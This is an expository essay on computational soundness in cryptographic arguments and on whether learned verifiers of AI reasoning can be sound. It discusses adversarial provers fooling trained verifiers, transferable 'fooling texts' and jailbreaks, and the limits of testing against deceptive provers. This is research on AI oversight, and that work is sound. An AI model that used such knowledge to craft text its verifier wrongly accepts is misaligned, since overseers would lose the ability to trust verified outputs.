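Reductions can also be chained. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2023), the lecturer builds a hash function for which any collision can be used to solve an older problem, the discrete logarithm. A small version takes two numbers a and b from 0 to 10 and returns 2ᵃ · 13ᵇ modulo 23. It has 121 inputs and only 11 outputs, so some inputs must collide. For example, (1, 0) and (5, 1) both give 2.

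The problem is to find an x for which 2ˣ equals 13 modulo 23. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so the collision means that 1 and 5 + x differ by a multiple of 11. This gives x = 7, which is correct because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. With a prime of several thousand bits, no known method finds x on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A cheating prover in Kilian's protocol could be used to find a collision, and therefore x.

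The chain ends in an unproven assumption, and the lecturer acknowledges that the only evidence for it is that people have failed to solve the problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve it in polynomial time, and ordinary computers can already solve it much faster than by trying every x. For common hash functions such as SHA-256, the chain is shorter because cryptographers directly assume that collisions are hard to find.

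Rothblum and Vadhan show that the PCP inside Kilian's protocol is hard to avoid. Their result covers any argument system whose reduction uses a cheating prover only by running it. Suppose a table lists every reply that a prover would give. Someone can check it by running the argument's verifier on it, which should accept, and then the reduction, which should fail to break the cryptographic problem. If the claim is false and the table convinces the verifier, the reduction will break the problem, so the table fails the check. The table therefore serves as a PCP, and the check is sound against every possible table. The check needs few look-ups if the argument has few rounds and the reduction runs the cheating prover only a few times. In such arguments, the computational assumption holds the prover to one string, and the check of that string is statistically sound.

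### The attacker's budget

In *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP*, Damgård and Pfitzmann (1997) point out that designers need more than a theorem about polynomial time. A designer has one hash function of a fixed size and wants to know how long an attacker would need to compute to reach a given chance of success.

Suppose an attacker evaluates a 256-bit hash function on t different inputs and knows no shortcut, so that the outputs might as well be random. The inputs form about t²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. As long as the result is small, the chance of a collision is therefore

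Pr[collision] ≈ t²/2 · 2⁻²⁵⁶ = t²/2²⁵⁷.

The times in the table assume 10¹⁵ evaluations per second, as a million machines would achieve with a billion each.

| Evaluations t | Time needed | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁰ | 19 minutes | 6 × 10⁻⁴² |
| 2⁸⁰ | 38 years | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 million years | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 2¹²⁰ | 42 trillion years | 1 in 131,000 |
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 quadrillion years | about 39 per cent |

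Doubling an attacker's effort quadruples the chance of success. There is no point at which the protocol changes from secure to insecure, so a statement about its security has to give both an amount of work and a probability of success. The same protocol with a 64-bit hash would be worthless, because an attacker would have a 39 per cent chance of success after 2³² evaluations, which one of these machines could do in a few seconds.

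A cheating prover can also succeed if the PCP check misses the error. With 40 checks this happens with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, however much computing power the prover has. Finding a collision becomes equally likely only after more than 2¹⁰⁸ evaluations, so until then the prover's best chance is that the check misses the error.

The reduction may weaken these figures. Suppose it runs the cheater 1,000 times and then finds a collision with half the cheater's chance of success. If the cheater makes 2⁸⁰ evaluations, the collision finder makes about 2⁹⁰ and succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁷⁷. The cheater's chance of success is then at most 2⁻⁷⁶ plus its chance of fooling the PCP verifier by luck, whereas applying the table directly would give 2⁻⁹⁷ in place of 2⁻⁷⁶. Damgård and Pfitzmann therefore track the exact loss in their reductions.

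Timing helps the verifier, because a cheating prover has to break the assumption before it sends its last message. Brassard and colleagues distinguish this kind of cheating from cheating afterwards with the help of the transcript. In Kilian's protocol, the prover learns the hash function only from the first message. If the verifier waits ten seconds for an answer, the million machines can do 10¹⁶ evaluations. A method that took two weeks would be too late to fool the verifier, though it would still expose a secret encrypted under the same assumption. A cautious verifier can also demand a run under each of several assumptions, so that a cheater would have to break all of them.

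The formula t²/2²⁵⁷ doesn't account for attacks faster than brute force. Damgård and Pfitzmann built an efficient argument on SHA-1, a hash function with 160-bit values, and estimated that a standard PC could process 20,000 logic gates per second at an error of 2⁻⁵⁰. Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force takes around 2⁸⁰ evaluations. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published a collision that took about 2⁶³, roughly 100,000 times fewer. The reduction was still valid, but its assumption that SHA-1 collisions are infeasible to find no longer held.

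### What the weaker guarantee buys

The main gain is short communication for any claim in NP. Under standard assumptions, the lower bounds for interactive proofs rule this out if soundness must hold against every prover. In Kilian's protocol, the number of bits exchanged grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length, if collisions are hard to find even with subexponential work. The protocol saves communication only for long proofs. For a satisfying setting of 10,000 variables, a single opening already takes more than 3,000 bits, so sending the setting itself takes fewer bits than running the protocol. When the PCP string grows from a billion bits to a trillion, each opening grows by only ten hash values.

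Barak and Goldreich go further and give one protocol for all claims of the form "some input makes program M accept x within t steps". The verifier's time is polynomial in the length of the claim, in which t is written in binary, so a limit of a trillion steps adds only 40 digits. A statistically sound protocol of this kind would let us decide every NP problem within one fixed polynomial amount of memory, say n³, even problems whose written proofs have length n¹⁰⁰, which nobody knows how to do.

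In their protocol, if t is very large, the honest prover may need more time than any cheating prover that the guarantee covers. A prover with enough time to prove such a claim honestly might therefore also have enough time to cheat. They reply that typical applications never require the honest prover to prove claims of that size.

Arguments can also offer stronger secrecy than proofs. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true, and perfect zero-knowledge if this holds exactly. Brassard and colleagues gave a perfect zero-knowledge argument for satisfiability, whereas other researchers had proved that a perfect zero-knowledge proof for any NP-complete problem would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. These results appear to conflict if "proof" and "argument" are treated as synonyms, and Brassard and Crépeau use them to show why the distinction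 matters.

Computational soundness relies on an unproved assumption and a limit on the attacker's computing power, and its security level falls as computers and algorithms improve. The prover also has to write out the computation behind the claim as an explicit string, which is a problem if some of the steps depend on human judgement.

### Repeating an argument

Repeating an interactive proof k times lowers its soundness error from s to sᵏ, even if the runs happen in parallel, which keeps the number of rounds the same. For arguments with a constant error, Damgård and Pfitzmann prove that independent runs done one after another also reduce the error exponentially against provers that may use stored advice. Parallel runs reduce the error of arguments less reliably.

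*Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2012) gives a protocol that shows how they can fail. The verifier holds a secret decryption key. It encrypts a random bit and sends the ciphertext B. The prover may send back one ciphertext, and if it differs from B, the verifier decrypts it and returns the result. The prover must then name the bit. A cheating prover without the key can't do much better than guess, so it succeeds about half the time.

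Running the protocol twice in parallel should lower the prover's chance of success from a half to a quarter, but instead raises it to nearly one. The verifier sends the ciphertext B₁ in the first run and B₂ in the second. The prover submits B₂ for decryption in the first run and B₁ in the second. Neither is the forbidden ciphertext in its run, so the verifier decrypts both, and the prover names both bits correctly. The attack fails if the second run starts only after the first has ended.

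An unlimited prover gains nothing from a swap like this, because it could decrypt the bits without help. A limited prover uses the verifier in one run to do computations that it needs for the other, so a theorem that holds for proofs can fail for arguments.

In most argument systems the verifier has no such secret key, but the problem can still arise. Pietrzak and Wikström report that, for any number k, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor constructed a four-message protocol whose error doesn't fall at all under k parallel runs. Its messages grow longer with k, which left open whether some larger number of repetitions would always help. Under cryptographic assumptions, Pietrzak and Wikström answered this with an eight-message argument whose error is 3/4 and never falls below 1/17 under any polynomial number of parallel runs.

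Parallel repetition does work for arguments with at most three messages, and for those in which the verifier sends only random coins, as in Kilian's protocol. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer calls the counterexamples very contrived and guesses that repetition works for any natural argument. For protocols outside the proven cases, designers have only that guess to rely on. This is one reason why definitions of arguments require negligible error from the start, whereas definitions of proofs can allow an error of 1/2.

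Repetition also helps less when all the runs rely on the same hash function, as they often do in practice, even when the runs follow one another. An attacker that finds one collision can then cheat in every run. If its chance of finding one is 2⁻⁴⁰, a hundred runs can't bring the error below 2⁻⁴⁰, let alone down to 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Removing the interaction

In many applications the verifier can't interact with the prover. For example, a server may want to publish one proof that thousands of people can check later. The standard solution is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which applies to protocols whose verifier only sends random coins. The prover computes these coins itself by applying a public hash function to the messages so far. In Kilian's protocol, the prover would hash the root to get the positions to open. Anyone can recompute the hash to check that the prover used those positions instead of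 choosing its own.

The prover can now make many attempts in private. If the questions would expose its false proof, it changes one bit of its string, computes a new root and gets new questions. A 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success was small when the prover had one attempt, but it is likely to succeed within 2⁴⁰ attempts, which the million machines could make in less than a second. The transformed protocol therefore needs many more checks to keep the chance of success small across all the attempts the prover can compute.

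Even with enough checks, the transform is known to be sound only in an idealised model, where a truly random function that everyone can query replaces the hash function. A real hash function is a short public program, and a protocol can refer to that program in ways that have no counterpart for a random function. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes earlier protocols, all contrived for the purpose, for which the transform is sound in the idealised model but fails with a real hash function. It shows that the transform can also fail for a protocol of practical interest.

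Experts differ on how much this matters. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but highly contrived, and unlikely to lead to practical attacks. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) gives more weight to the danger that idealised models create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Both views are consistent with the mathematics. The attack doesn't break every system that uses the transform, but a proof in the idealised model is no longer enough to show that a system is sound, even if nobody designed its protocol to fail.

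## What soundness means for a verifier learned from data

People wrote the verifiers in the graph protocol, sum-check and Kilian's protocol, and the soundness proofs rely on knowing exactly what those programs do. Nobody can read a learned verifier's rule in the same way. Training selects the rule for doing well on examples, so a guarantee has to extend from those examples to new problems and arguments.

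The guarantees that researchers have proposed for systems with learned parts often cover less than every false claim and every prover.

| Approach | Problems covered | Arguments covered | Trained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple verifier | Typical problems | Typical traces | Verifier |
| Trustable verifier | Most typical problems | Every trace | Verifier |
| Self-proving model | Every problem | Every prover | Prover |
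| Prover–verifier game | Problems like those in training | Provers that training reaches | Both |
| Frozen language models | Test questions | Provers in the test | Neither |

### Small error on typical traces

In their 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues start with the weakest goal. Let D be a distribution over pairs of a problem and a reasoning trace, such as the questions that reach a tutoring service and the solutions that its model writes. A perfect verifier h* labels each training trace as correct or gives the position of its first faulty step. A learned verifier h errs on a trace if it rejects a step before the first fault or lets the first fault pass. A simple verifier has to satisfy

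Pr over (problem, trace) from D [h errs] ≤ ε.

An unlucky training sample can mislead any learner, so the learner only has to reach this goal with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class H of candidate verifiers that includes h*. It can pick any candidate that makes no errors on the m training traces, and the required size of m follows from a short argument.

1. A candidate with an error rate above ε gets one random trace right with probability at most 1 − ε. It gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
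2. There are at most |H| such bad candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ once m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For example, suppose there are 20 rules of inference, some valid and some not, and H contains one verifier for each of the 2²⁰ possible sets of rules. Each verifier accepts exactly the steps that use a rule from its set. With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 1,847 traces for this class of about a million verifiers. Doubling the size of the class adds only 69 traces.

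The result covers only traces drawn from D, so it doesn't apply to a reasoner that rewrites its trace after a rejection.

### No faulty trace accepted on most problems

A trustable verifier has to withstand such rewriting. The distribution D now covers only problems, and a gold-standard reasoner g supplies the complete set g(x) of correct traces for each training problem x. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned verifier must satisfy

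Pr over x from D [h accepts every trace in g(x) and no other] ≥ 1 − ε.

On a problem where h succeeds, h accepts no incorrect trace, whether the trace comes from a weak model or an unbounded prover, and no matter how many earlier attempts h has rejected.

A finite training set can test this because every faulty trace has a first step where it departs from the correct ones. If the verifier rejects that step, the trace fails regardless of what follows. Suppose a problem has one correct trace of 10 steps, and 100 steps are possible at each point. There are 10²⁰ possible traces but only 990 first departures, and the learner can generate all 990 as negative examples.

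The counting argument then works as before, with problems in place of traces. A verifier that would fail on more than a share ε of problems has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ of failing on none of m training problems. So 1,847 problems are enough in the same example, although each comes with up to a thousand labelled pieces of reasoning.

A verifier this strict can also be used to find the proof. Someone could offer it each of the 100 possible first steps until it accepts one, repeat this for each later step, and have the whole proof after at most 1,000 queries. Balcan and colleagues conclude that verifying in this sense is equivalent to generating when the set of steps is small and each problem has one gold-standard trace. They also define a weaker version that only has to reject complete faulty traces. Meeting this weaker requirement can be much easier than generating a proof, since a puzzle's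 solution may be easy to check even when it is hard to find.

The remaining weakness is that the guarantee holds only on average over problems. With ε = 0.01, one problem in a hundred may still have a trace that fools the verifier. This is tolerable if the problems arrive independently of the prover. But if the prover can choose them, for instance by deciding how to divide a theorem into lemmas, it may choose problems that have such a trace.

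### When a problem has many correct proofs

Most mathematical problems have far too many correct proofs to list. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a learner that sees one random correct trace for each training problem and no faulty ones. A verifier that accepts everything would fit this data, so the learner can no longer safely pick any verifier consistent with it.

The algorithm keeps every candidate in H that accepts all the training traces, and accepts a new trace only if all the kept candidates accept it. Since h* is one of them, the combined verifier never accepts a trace that h* rejects. This holds for every problem and trace, so the verifier's soundness error relative to h* is zero against every prover, and only its completeness depends on the training data.

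In the example with 20 rules, the algorithm allows exactly the rules that have appeared in the training traces. It never allows an invalid rule, but it rejects correct proofs that use a valid rule missing from those traces.

For an arbitrary class, completeness can be very expensive. A million survivors might each reject only a few correct traces, but the combined verifier rejects a trace if any one of them does. The proof therefore has to count sets of candidates instead of single candidates. If the members of a set would together reject more than a share r of correct traces, they all survive m training traces with probability at most (1 − r)ᵐ. There are 2^|H| sets, so with probability at least 1 − δ the combined verifier rejects at most a share

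(|H| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of correct traces. Suppose we want it to accept at least 90 per cent of the correct traces on 99 per cent of problems. To miss this target it would have to reject at least 0.1 per cent of correct traces overall. With |H| = 2²⁰ and δ = 0.01, the formula then asks for about 727 million training traces.

The 20 rules need far fewer traces, because the rules shared by any two sets form another set in the class. For classes with this property, the bound again depends on ln |H|, which gives about 18,000 traces up to a constant factor.

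Without such structure, every learning algorithm needs a large number of training traces. Suppose the possible traces for one problem fall into 1,000 equal groups, one of which is faulty, and H has one verifier for each group that could be faulty. A correct training trace shows that its own group is not faulty, but not which other group is. After 250 traces, at least 750 groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts half of the correct traces must accept some from about 250 of these unseen groups, so it accepts a faulty trace with probability around one third.

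### What these guarantees assume

All these results require h* to be in the class. Suppose instead that every candidate accepts the sentence "the other case follows by symmetry" without checking for symmetry. The algorithm that accepts only when all candidates accept will then accept it too, and no amount of correct training data will remove the flaw.

Balcan and colleagues also prove a result for classes without a perfect member. The learner then finds a verifier whose error rate is within ε of the best candidate's, but the number of labelled examples it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Choosing among 20 language models with ε = δ = 0.01 would take about 166,000 labelled examples. If the best model fails on 15 per cent of cases, the chosen one may fail on 16 per cent. The result is useful for model selection, but it does not guarantee that the verifier never accepts a faulty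 trace.

It is hard to make the class large enough to include h* and still keep the bounds small. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The logarithmic bound is then about a trillion labelled traces, and the linear bound is a number with almost five billion digits. The theorems therefore give no practical assurance for a network of this size, though it may still learn, since real networks often learn from much less data than such bounds suggest.

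The definition of "correct" is also restrictive, because any trace that the gold standard doesn't contain counts as faulty. If the gold standard proves the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n only by pairing the first number with the last, a valid proof by induction is faulty under this definition.

Constructing negative examples also requires a finite set of possible steps. A length limit ensures this, but natural language still allows about 10⁹⁴ steps of 20 word pieces. The number of training problems needn't grow with the number of possible steps. But the learner must ensure that its verifier rejects every first departure, and it can't check 10⁹⁴ of them one by one.

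### Self-proving models

These difficulties disappear if only the prover is learned. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), a person writes the verifier V and proves that it is sound. A model then learns to answer questions and to convince V that its answers are right.

Lecture slides from MIT define a model as self-proving with error ε if, for a random input from a distribution μ, it produces an answer and convinces the verifier V to accept it with probability at least 1 − ε. If V has soundness error δ, the model's answers are correct with probability at least 1 − δ − ε, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most δ and rejects with probability at most ε, whether the answer is right or wrong.

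V can be simple, for example when it checks the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 84 and 30, a model outputs the answer 6 and the equation 3 · 30 − 1 · 84 = 6. V checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 3 · 30 − 1 · 84, so none can be larger than 6. The answer 3 could never pass, because every integer combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

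Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train the prover. In Transcript Learning, the prover imitates conversations that the verifier V accepted. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, it generates its own conversations with V and is rewarded for those V accepts. Their proof that Transcript Learning converges assumes, among other conditions, that the training objective is convex, which is generally not true for deep networks.

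In an experiment on greatest common divisors, a small transformer without proof training was correct on 99.8 per cent of inputs. With Transcript Learning, it was correct on 98.8 per cent but proved only 60.3 per cent of its answers. When the training transcripts also included annotations, it proved 96.7 per cent. Training without annotations left many correct answers unproved, but it did not make the verifier V accept wrong ones.

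So soundness here has its full classical meaning. The distribution μ affects only how often the model succeeds. But someone must write a sound verifier for the task, and nobody knows how to do that for open-ended reasoning in natural language.

### Prover–verifier games

Other researchers train the verifier too, against a prover that tries to mislead it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a game between two networks. The prover sends one message supporting a fixed answer, whether or not that answer is right, and the verifier then decides whether to accept the answer. The verifier is rewarded for deciding correctly, and the prover for getting its answer accepted.

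If the verifier must choose a strategy first and the prover then picks its best reply, a good verifier is one that does well even against that reply. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. It resembles the soundness condition because that condition also fixes the verifier before considering every prover.

But Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for some problems with a valid proof system, being such an equilibrium in this one-message game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strategy to be valid.

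Because accuracy is averaged over claims, the more accurate of two verifiers can have the higher soundness error. Suppose 1 per cent of claims are false, a tenth of these are of a rare type, and training can produce only two verifiers, both of which accept every true claim. The first rejects each false claim with probability 1/2, so it errs on 0.5 per cent of all claims and has a soundness error of 1/2, which repetition can lower. The second rejects all the common false claims and accepts all the rare ones. Its soundness error is 1, but training for accuracy selects it because it errs on only 0.1 per cent of all claims.

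Hammond and Adam-Day respond with protocols in which the verifier can ask several rounds of questions. With one message from one prover, a verifier can check only claims in NP, but with many rounds it can check claims in PSPACE. If there are two provers that can't see each other's conversations, the verifier can compare their answers and so check claims in NEXP, the class whose written proofs may be exponentially long. Hammond and Adam-Day test their protocols on a toy version of the graph problem and on code validation with language models.

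These classes describe ideal players, with provers that can follow any strategy. A trained prover is a network with particular parameters, and gradient descent usually finds only a local equilibrium, in which no nearby setting of the parameters does better. A very different prover might still defeat the verifier. Training for the worst case instead of the average doesn't solve this, because the worst case is taken only over the problems in the dataset and the provers that appear during training.

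*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) applies the one-message game to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems, and reports a tension between a model's performance and the legibility of its solutions. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, over several rounds of training the verifier became more robust to adversarial attacks and the helpful prover more accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that people with limited time also found the solutions easier to check.

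Such results can show that a verifier has improved, but they don't bound its soundness error. Suppose the current prover writes a million attacks and the verifier rejects them all. With 95 per cent confidence, this prover's success rate is below three in a million. Now suppose some text would fool the verifier, and this prover writes it with probability 10⁻¹². The million attacks would almost certainly miss it, but another model, or the same one after more training, might write it every time.

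### Trained verifiers of written proofs

More recent systems apply trained verifiers to whole mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to find faults in proofs and uses its judgments to improve a model that writes them. As the proof-writing model improves, its proofs become harder to judge, so the developers alternate between training proof writing and training verification.

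A verifier can also report faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues reduce this with meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported faults are real. This protects good proofs from false objections, but it improves soundness less because it can't catch faults that the verifier fails to report.

Human experts can't label every difficult proof, so the system runs more verification on the rest and uses the results as new labels. This can correct random errors. But if every run misses the same gap, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it because the earlier verifier's judgment is now the gold standard.

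A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasons. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of counting the triples (a, b, c) of integers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The correct answer is 48, but a model answered 54. A verifier without special training correctly rejected the solution, but then endorsed 54 in its written feedback. It also treated "all three sums are odd" as a possible case, although the three sums add up to the even number 2(a + b + c) and so can't all be odd.

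A test that checks only verdicts would count this as a success, but that success gives little reason to think the verifier would reject the same mistake in different words. In a similar example about packing squares, the trained verifier identified the step where the student's argument failed, while the untrained one again contradicted its own verdict. Better feedback is evidence of a better verifier, but none of these training methods provides a bound that holds over all traces.

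### Frozen models and repeated questions

The easiest option is to use existing language models without further training. In *Trust but Verify*, the prover breaks its answer into three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest of them, for up to 12 rounds. If each round independently passed a false claim with probability at most 0.1, five rounds would reduce the error to at most one in 100,000, as repetition does for interactive proofs.

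*Trust but Verify* doesn't claim this bound for its models, and dependence between the rounds is a good reason not to. Suppose a network wrongly passes false claims 10 per cent of the time on average. Every false claim might have a 10 per cent chance of passing each round, or the network might always pass one false claim in ten and always reject the others. In the second case, asking five times leaves the error at 10 per cent. In general, if each false claim has its own probability p of passing each round, the share that survives T rounds is the average of pᵀ, which is never smaller than the Tth power of the average p.

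The same effect appears when a model answers the same question repeatedly. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in all eight samples on 142, and 12 of those answers were wrong. A single answer was right about 80 per cent of the time. If errors were independent across samples, with a 20 per cent chance each time, the probability of eight wrong answers to a question would be about 2.6 in a million, and we would expect 0.0005 such questions instead of 12. The samples all came from one set of weights, so they shared the same gaps in knowledge.

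The problem also appears when one model plays both roles. When Sonnet was both prover and verifier in a single call, it accepted its own answer every time unless the instructions required it to raise at least one challenge. Even with that requirement, the answers it accepted were only about 14 percentage points more accurate than those it did not accept. The difference was 29 points when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the questioning under a similar rule.

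A separate verifier doesn't help if it lacks the knowledge to judge the claim. In *Trust but Verify*, Zhang and colleagues report that on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25 per cent of its right ones. They suggest that Haiku challenged what it vaguely recognised and accepted what it couldn't evaluate at all. More rounds of the same questioning would not supply the missing knowledge.

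Repetition can still work without independent rounds. Zhang and colleagues instead require that a false claim have probability at most q of passing the next check, whatever has happened so far and however the prover replies. The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1, multiplies it by 1/q after each passed check, and accepts when it reaches 1/δ. The reviewer rejects as soon as a check fails.

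When a claim is false, the reviewer is like a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair or worse. Each passed check multiplies the coins by 1/q but occurs with probability at most q, so the expected number of coins never rises. The chance of ever reaching 20 coins is therefore at most 1/20. With δ = 0.05 and q = 1/2, five passed checks are enough to reach 20. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the bound for a single check rises to 0.55, and five passes fall just short, so a sixth is needed.

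The reviewer may also follow up suspicious answers, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a properly random check, but this makes the review longer. For a schedule with 100 requirements and the same 90 per cent reliability, the reviewer needs more than 300 passed checks even if every round is random, and more than 600 if only half the rounds are random.

In these examples q comes from a random draw that the prover can't influence. There is no comparable number for a language model's opinion. Zhang and colleagues say their own tests with deceptive provers can't supply q either, because the tests cover only two strategies. Their theorem also applies only to one review of one fixed claim. If a prover may revise its answer and start again, six reviews with δ = 0.05 can have a combined error of up to 30 per cent.

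## Can one fixed learned verifier be computationally sound?

Suppose a company publishes a trained network that reads a claim and an argument and then accepts or rejects. Suppose also that some 2,000-character text makes it accept a false claim, but nobody has found that text. Finding it might take more computation than anyone has, but that alone would not make the network computationally sound.

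But computational soundness requires every prover below a certain size to fail, and one of these provers is a program that just prints the text. It needs about 16,000 bits of storage, finishes almost at once and does no searching. Nobody knows how to write this program, but the definition still covers it, so some efficient prover can cheat this network.

*On the Possibility of One-Message Weak Zero-Knowledge* (Barak and Pass) states the general result for systems in which the prover sends a single message. If any message makes the verifier accept a false claim, a polynomial-size circuit can store that message and send it, so soundness against all polynomial-size circuits is the same as soundness against every prover. The same holds for a verifier that samples its verdict, because the circuit can store the message most likely to be accepted.

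Kilian's protocol also has a fixed verifier program, but its verifier starts by sending a randomly chosen hash function. A cheating prover would need a stored answer for each function the verifier might choose. Most learned verifiers take one text and make no random choice that the text has to match, so a single stored answer is enough to fool them.

Cryptographers met the same problem with hash functions. A fixed function such as SHA-1 has collisions, so a very short program can print one. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, explains that calling such a function collision-resistant means that no efficient collision-finding algorithm is "known to man", which doesn't look like a mathematical statement.

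No counting argument shows that every learned verifier has a fooling text. But a developer who has seen a verifier accept a false claim in testing already has a fooling text for it.

Cryptographers have found four ways around the problem for hash functions and zero-knowledge proofs. Applying them to learned verifiers is an extrapolation that does not appear in the original papers.

### Drawing the verifier at random

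The traditional solution, which Kilian's protocol uses, is to pick the hash function from a family using a random public key. The key is chosen after the attacking algorithm C is fixed, so a pair of inputs stored in C helps only if it collides under that key. If the functions behave like random ones with 256-bit outputs, the chance that any of a trillion stored pairs collides is about 2⁻²¹⁶. To do better, C has to compute something from the key.

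Rogaway thinks this describes real hash functions poorly. One could call SHA-1's 160-bit starting value its key, but NIST, the US standards institute, never indicated that it had chosen the value at random. A method that found collisions for this value would probably work for others too.

For a learned verifier, the natural counterpart of the key is the training seed, the random numbers that set the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Write V_k for the network trained with seed k. A prover that has stored a false claim x and a text t succeeds with probability

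p = Pr over k [V_k accepts (x, t)].

The corresponding number is tiny in a good hash family, but it could be close to 1 among networks trained on the same data. For example, if the data contained almost no unjustified appeals to symmetry, every seed may produce a network that accepts "the other case follows by symmetry" even when it doesn't. Retraining can remove mistakes that came from the seed, but mistakes that came from the data or the labels are likely to return.

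Networks share weaknesses. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) point out in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that an input built to fool one model can also fool others. Researchers first saw this in image classifiers and later with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to disregard its safety training.

An organisation could train ten networks with fresh seeds and accept only what all ten accept. If each network has probability p of accepting a text chosen before training, the text passes all ten with probability p¹⁰. This is about six in a million for p = 0.3, but still 90 per cent for p = 0.99. Training new verifiers therefore gives little protection against mistakes that nearly all of them make, though it works well against idiosyncratic ones.

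The calculation also requires the prover to choose its text before training. If the weights are public, the prover can search for a text that fools all ten networks. The keyed definition accounts for this kind of search by giving C the key and requiring that no efficient algorithm can turn a key into a collision. For some hash functions, a reduction shows that such an algorithm would solve an old problem in number theory. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that turning a network's weights into a fooling text is hard.

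If the weights are kept secret, the prover can't use them to search for a text that fools the verifier, but it can still submit texts and learn from the verdicts. It can also train a similar network, find a text that fools it, and try that text on the secret one. How much harder secrecy makes the attack depends on how many verdicts the prover gets and how often a text that fools its own network also fools the secret one.

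### What people know how to find

Rogaway's own solution keeps the hash function fixed and changes the form of the theorems. A conventional theorem says that if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then an efficient collision finder exists. For a fixed hash function this is trivially true, because an efficient collision finder always exists. Rogaway asks for an explicit procedure that converts any attack into a collision, so that anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision.

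Digital signatures provide an example. A signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce, but that anyone can check. To sign a long message, the signer first hashes it and then signs the hash. Suppose a forger obtains signatures on messages of its choice and then produces a valid signature on a new message X*. The procedure compares the hash of X* with the hashes of the earlier messages. If it equals one of them, the two messages are a collision. Otherwise the forger has signed a value that the signer never signed, and so has broken the underlying signature scheme. Therefore

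forger's success rate ≤ success rate at finding collisions + success rate at breaking the underlying scheme.

The theorem can be stated without defining "hard", and it is useful before anyone settles whether the underlying problem is hard. Rogaway notes that if people need 100 years to learn how to factor huge numbers, a signature scheme with an explicit reduction to factoring is safe from forgery for those 100 years. In the strongest version of these theorems, the attacker need not understand its own method. Rogaway counts a sealed device that does the job, or a brain that happens to do it well, as having the means. A language model that fools a verifier for reasons nobody understands would also count.

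Theorems of this kind are possible for systems built around a learned verifier V. Suppose a system splits a proof into 50 lemmas, has V judge the argument for each one, and uses an ordinary program to check that the lemmas together imply the theorem. If the theorem is false, at least one lemma is false. Anyone who gets a false theorem accepted has therefore produced 50 arguments that V accepts, at least one of which is a fooling text for V. So the system is sound as long as nobody can find a fooling text for V.

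It remains an assumption that nobody can fool V, and the only evidence for it is that attempts have failed. Many cryptographers study the same few hash functions for years, while developers may replace a network within months, and the new network starts with no record of failed attacks.

A hash collision is also easy to recognise, because anyone can compute the two hashes and compare them. To recognise a fooling text, someone has to know that its claim is false. This is easy for the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, but much harder for a disputed claim about history or medicine. Some successful attacks on V might therefore go unnoticed.

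### Provers without stored answers

Another approach is to exclude stored answers from the threat model. Barak and Pass require soundness only against uniform provers. A uniform prover is a single program of fixed size that has to work for every input length. It can store answers for a few lengths but must compute the rest. Any such program running in polynomial time must have only a negligible chance of producing a false claim together with an accepted proof.

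They use this notion to build a one-message proof that reveals almost nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The prover sends a commitment c and proves the statement "either the claim is true, or c contains a collision" without revealing which half holds. An honest prover relies on the first half. A cheating prover needs a collision, which a polynomial-time uniform program can't find if the hash function is good enough. The proof reveals so little because a slower program can find a collision and use it to imitate the honest prover without any information about why the claim is true.

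A non-uniform prover with one stored collision defeats this system. Barak and Pass call uniform soundness highly problematic when the proof is part of a larger system, and they present their result more as marking the limits of zero-knowledge than as a practical protocol.

A single trained network has no input length that grows to infinity, so the definition of uniform soundness doesn't settle whether it is sound. A program of fixed length can contain a 100-character phrase that makes the network accept a false claim. Applying the definition would require a sequence of increasingly large verifiers whose soundness error shrinks as they grow.

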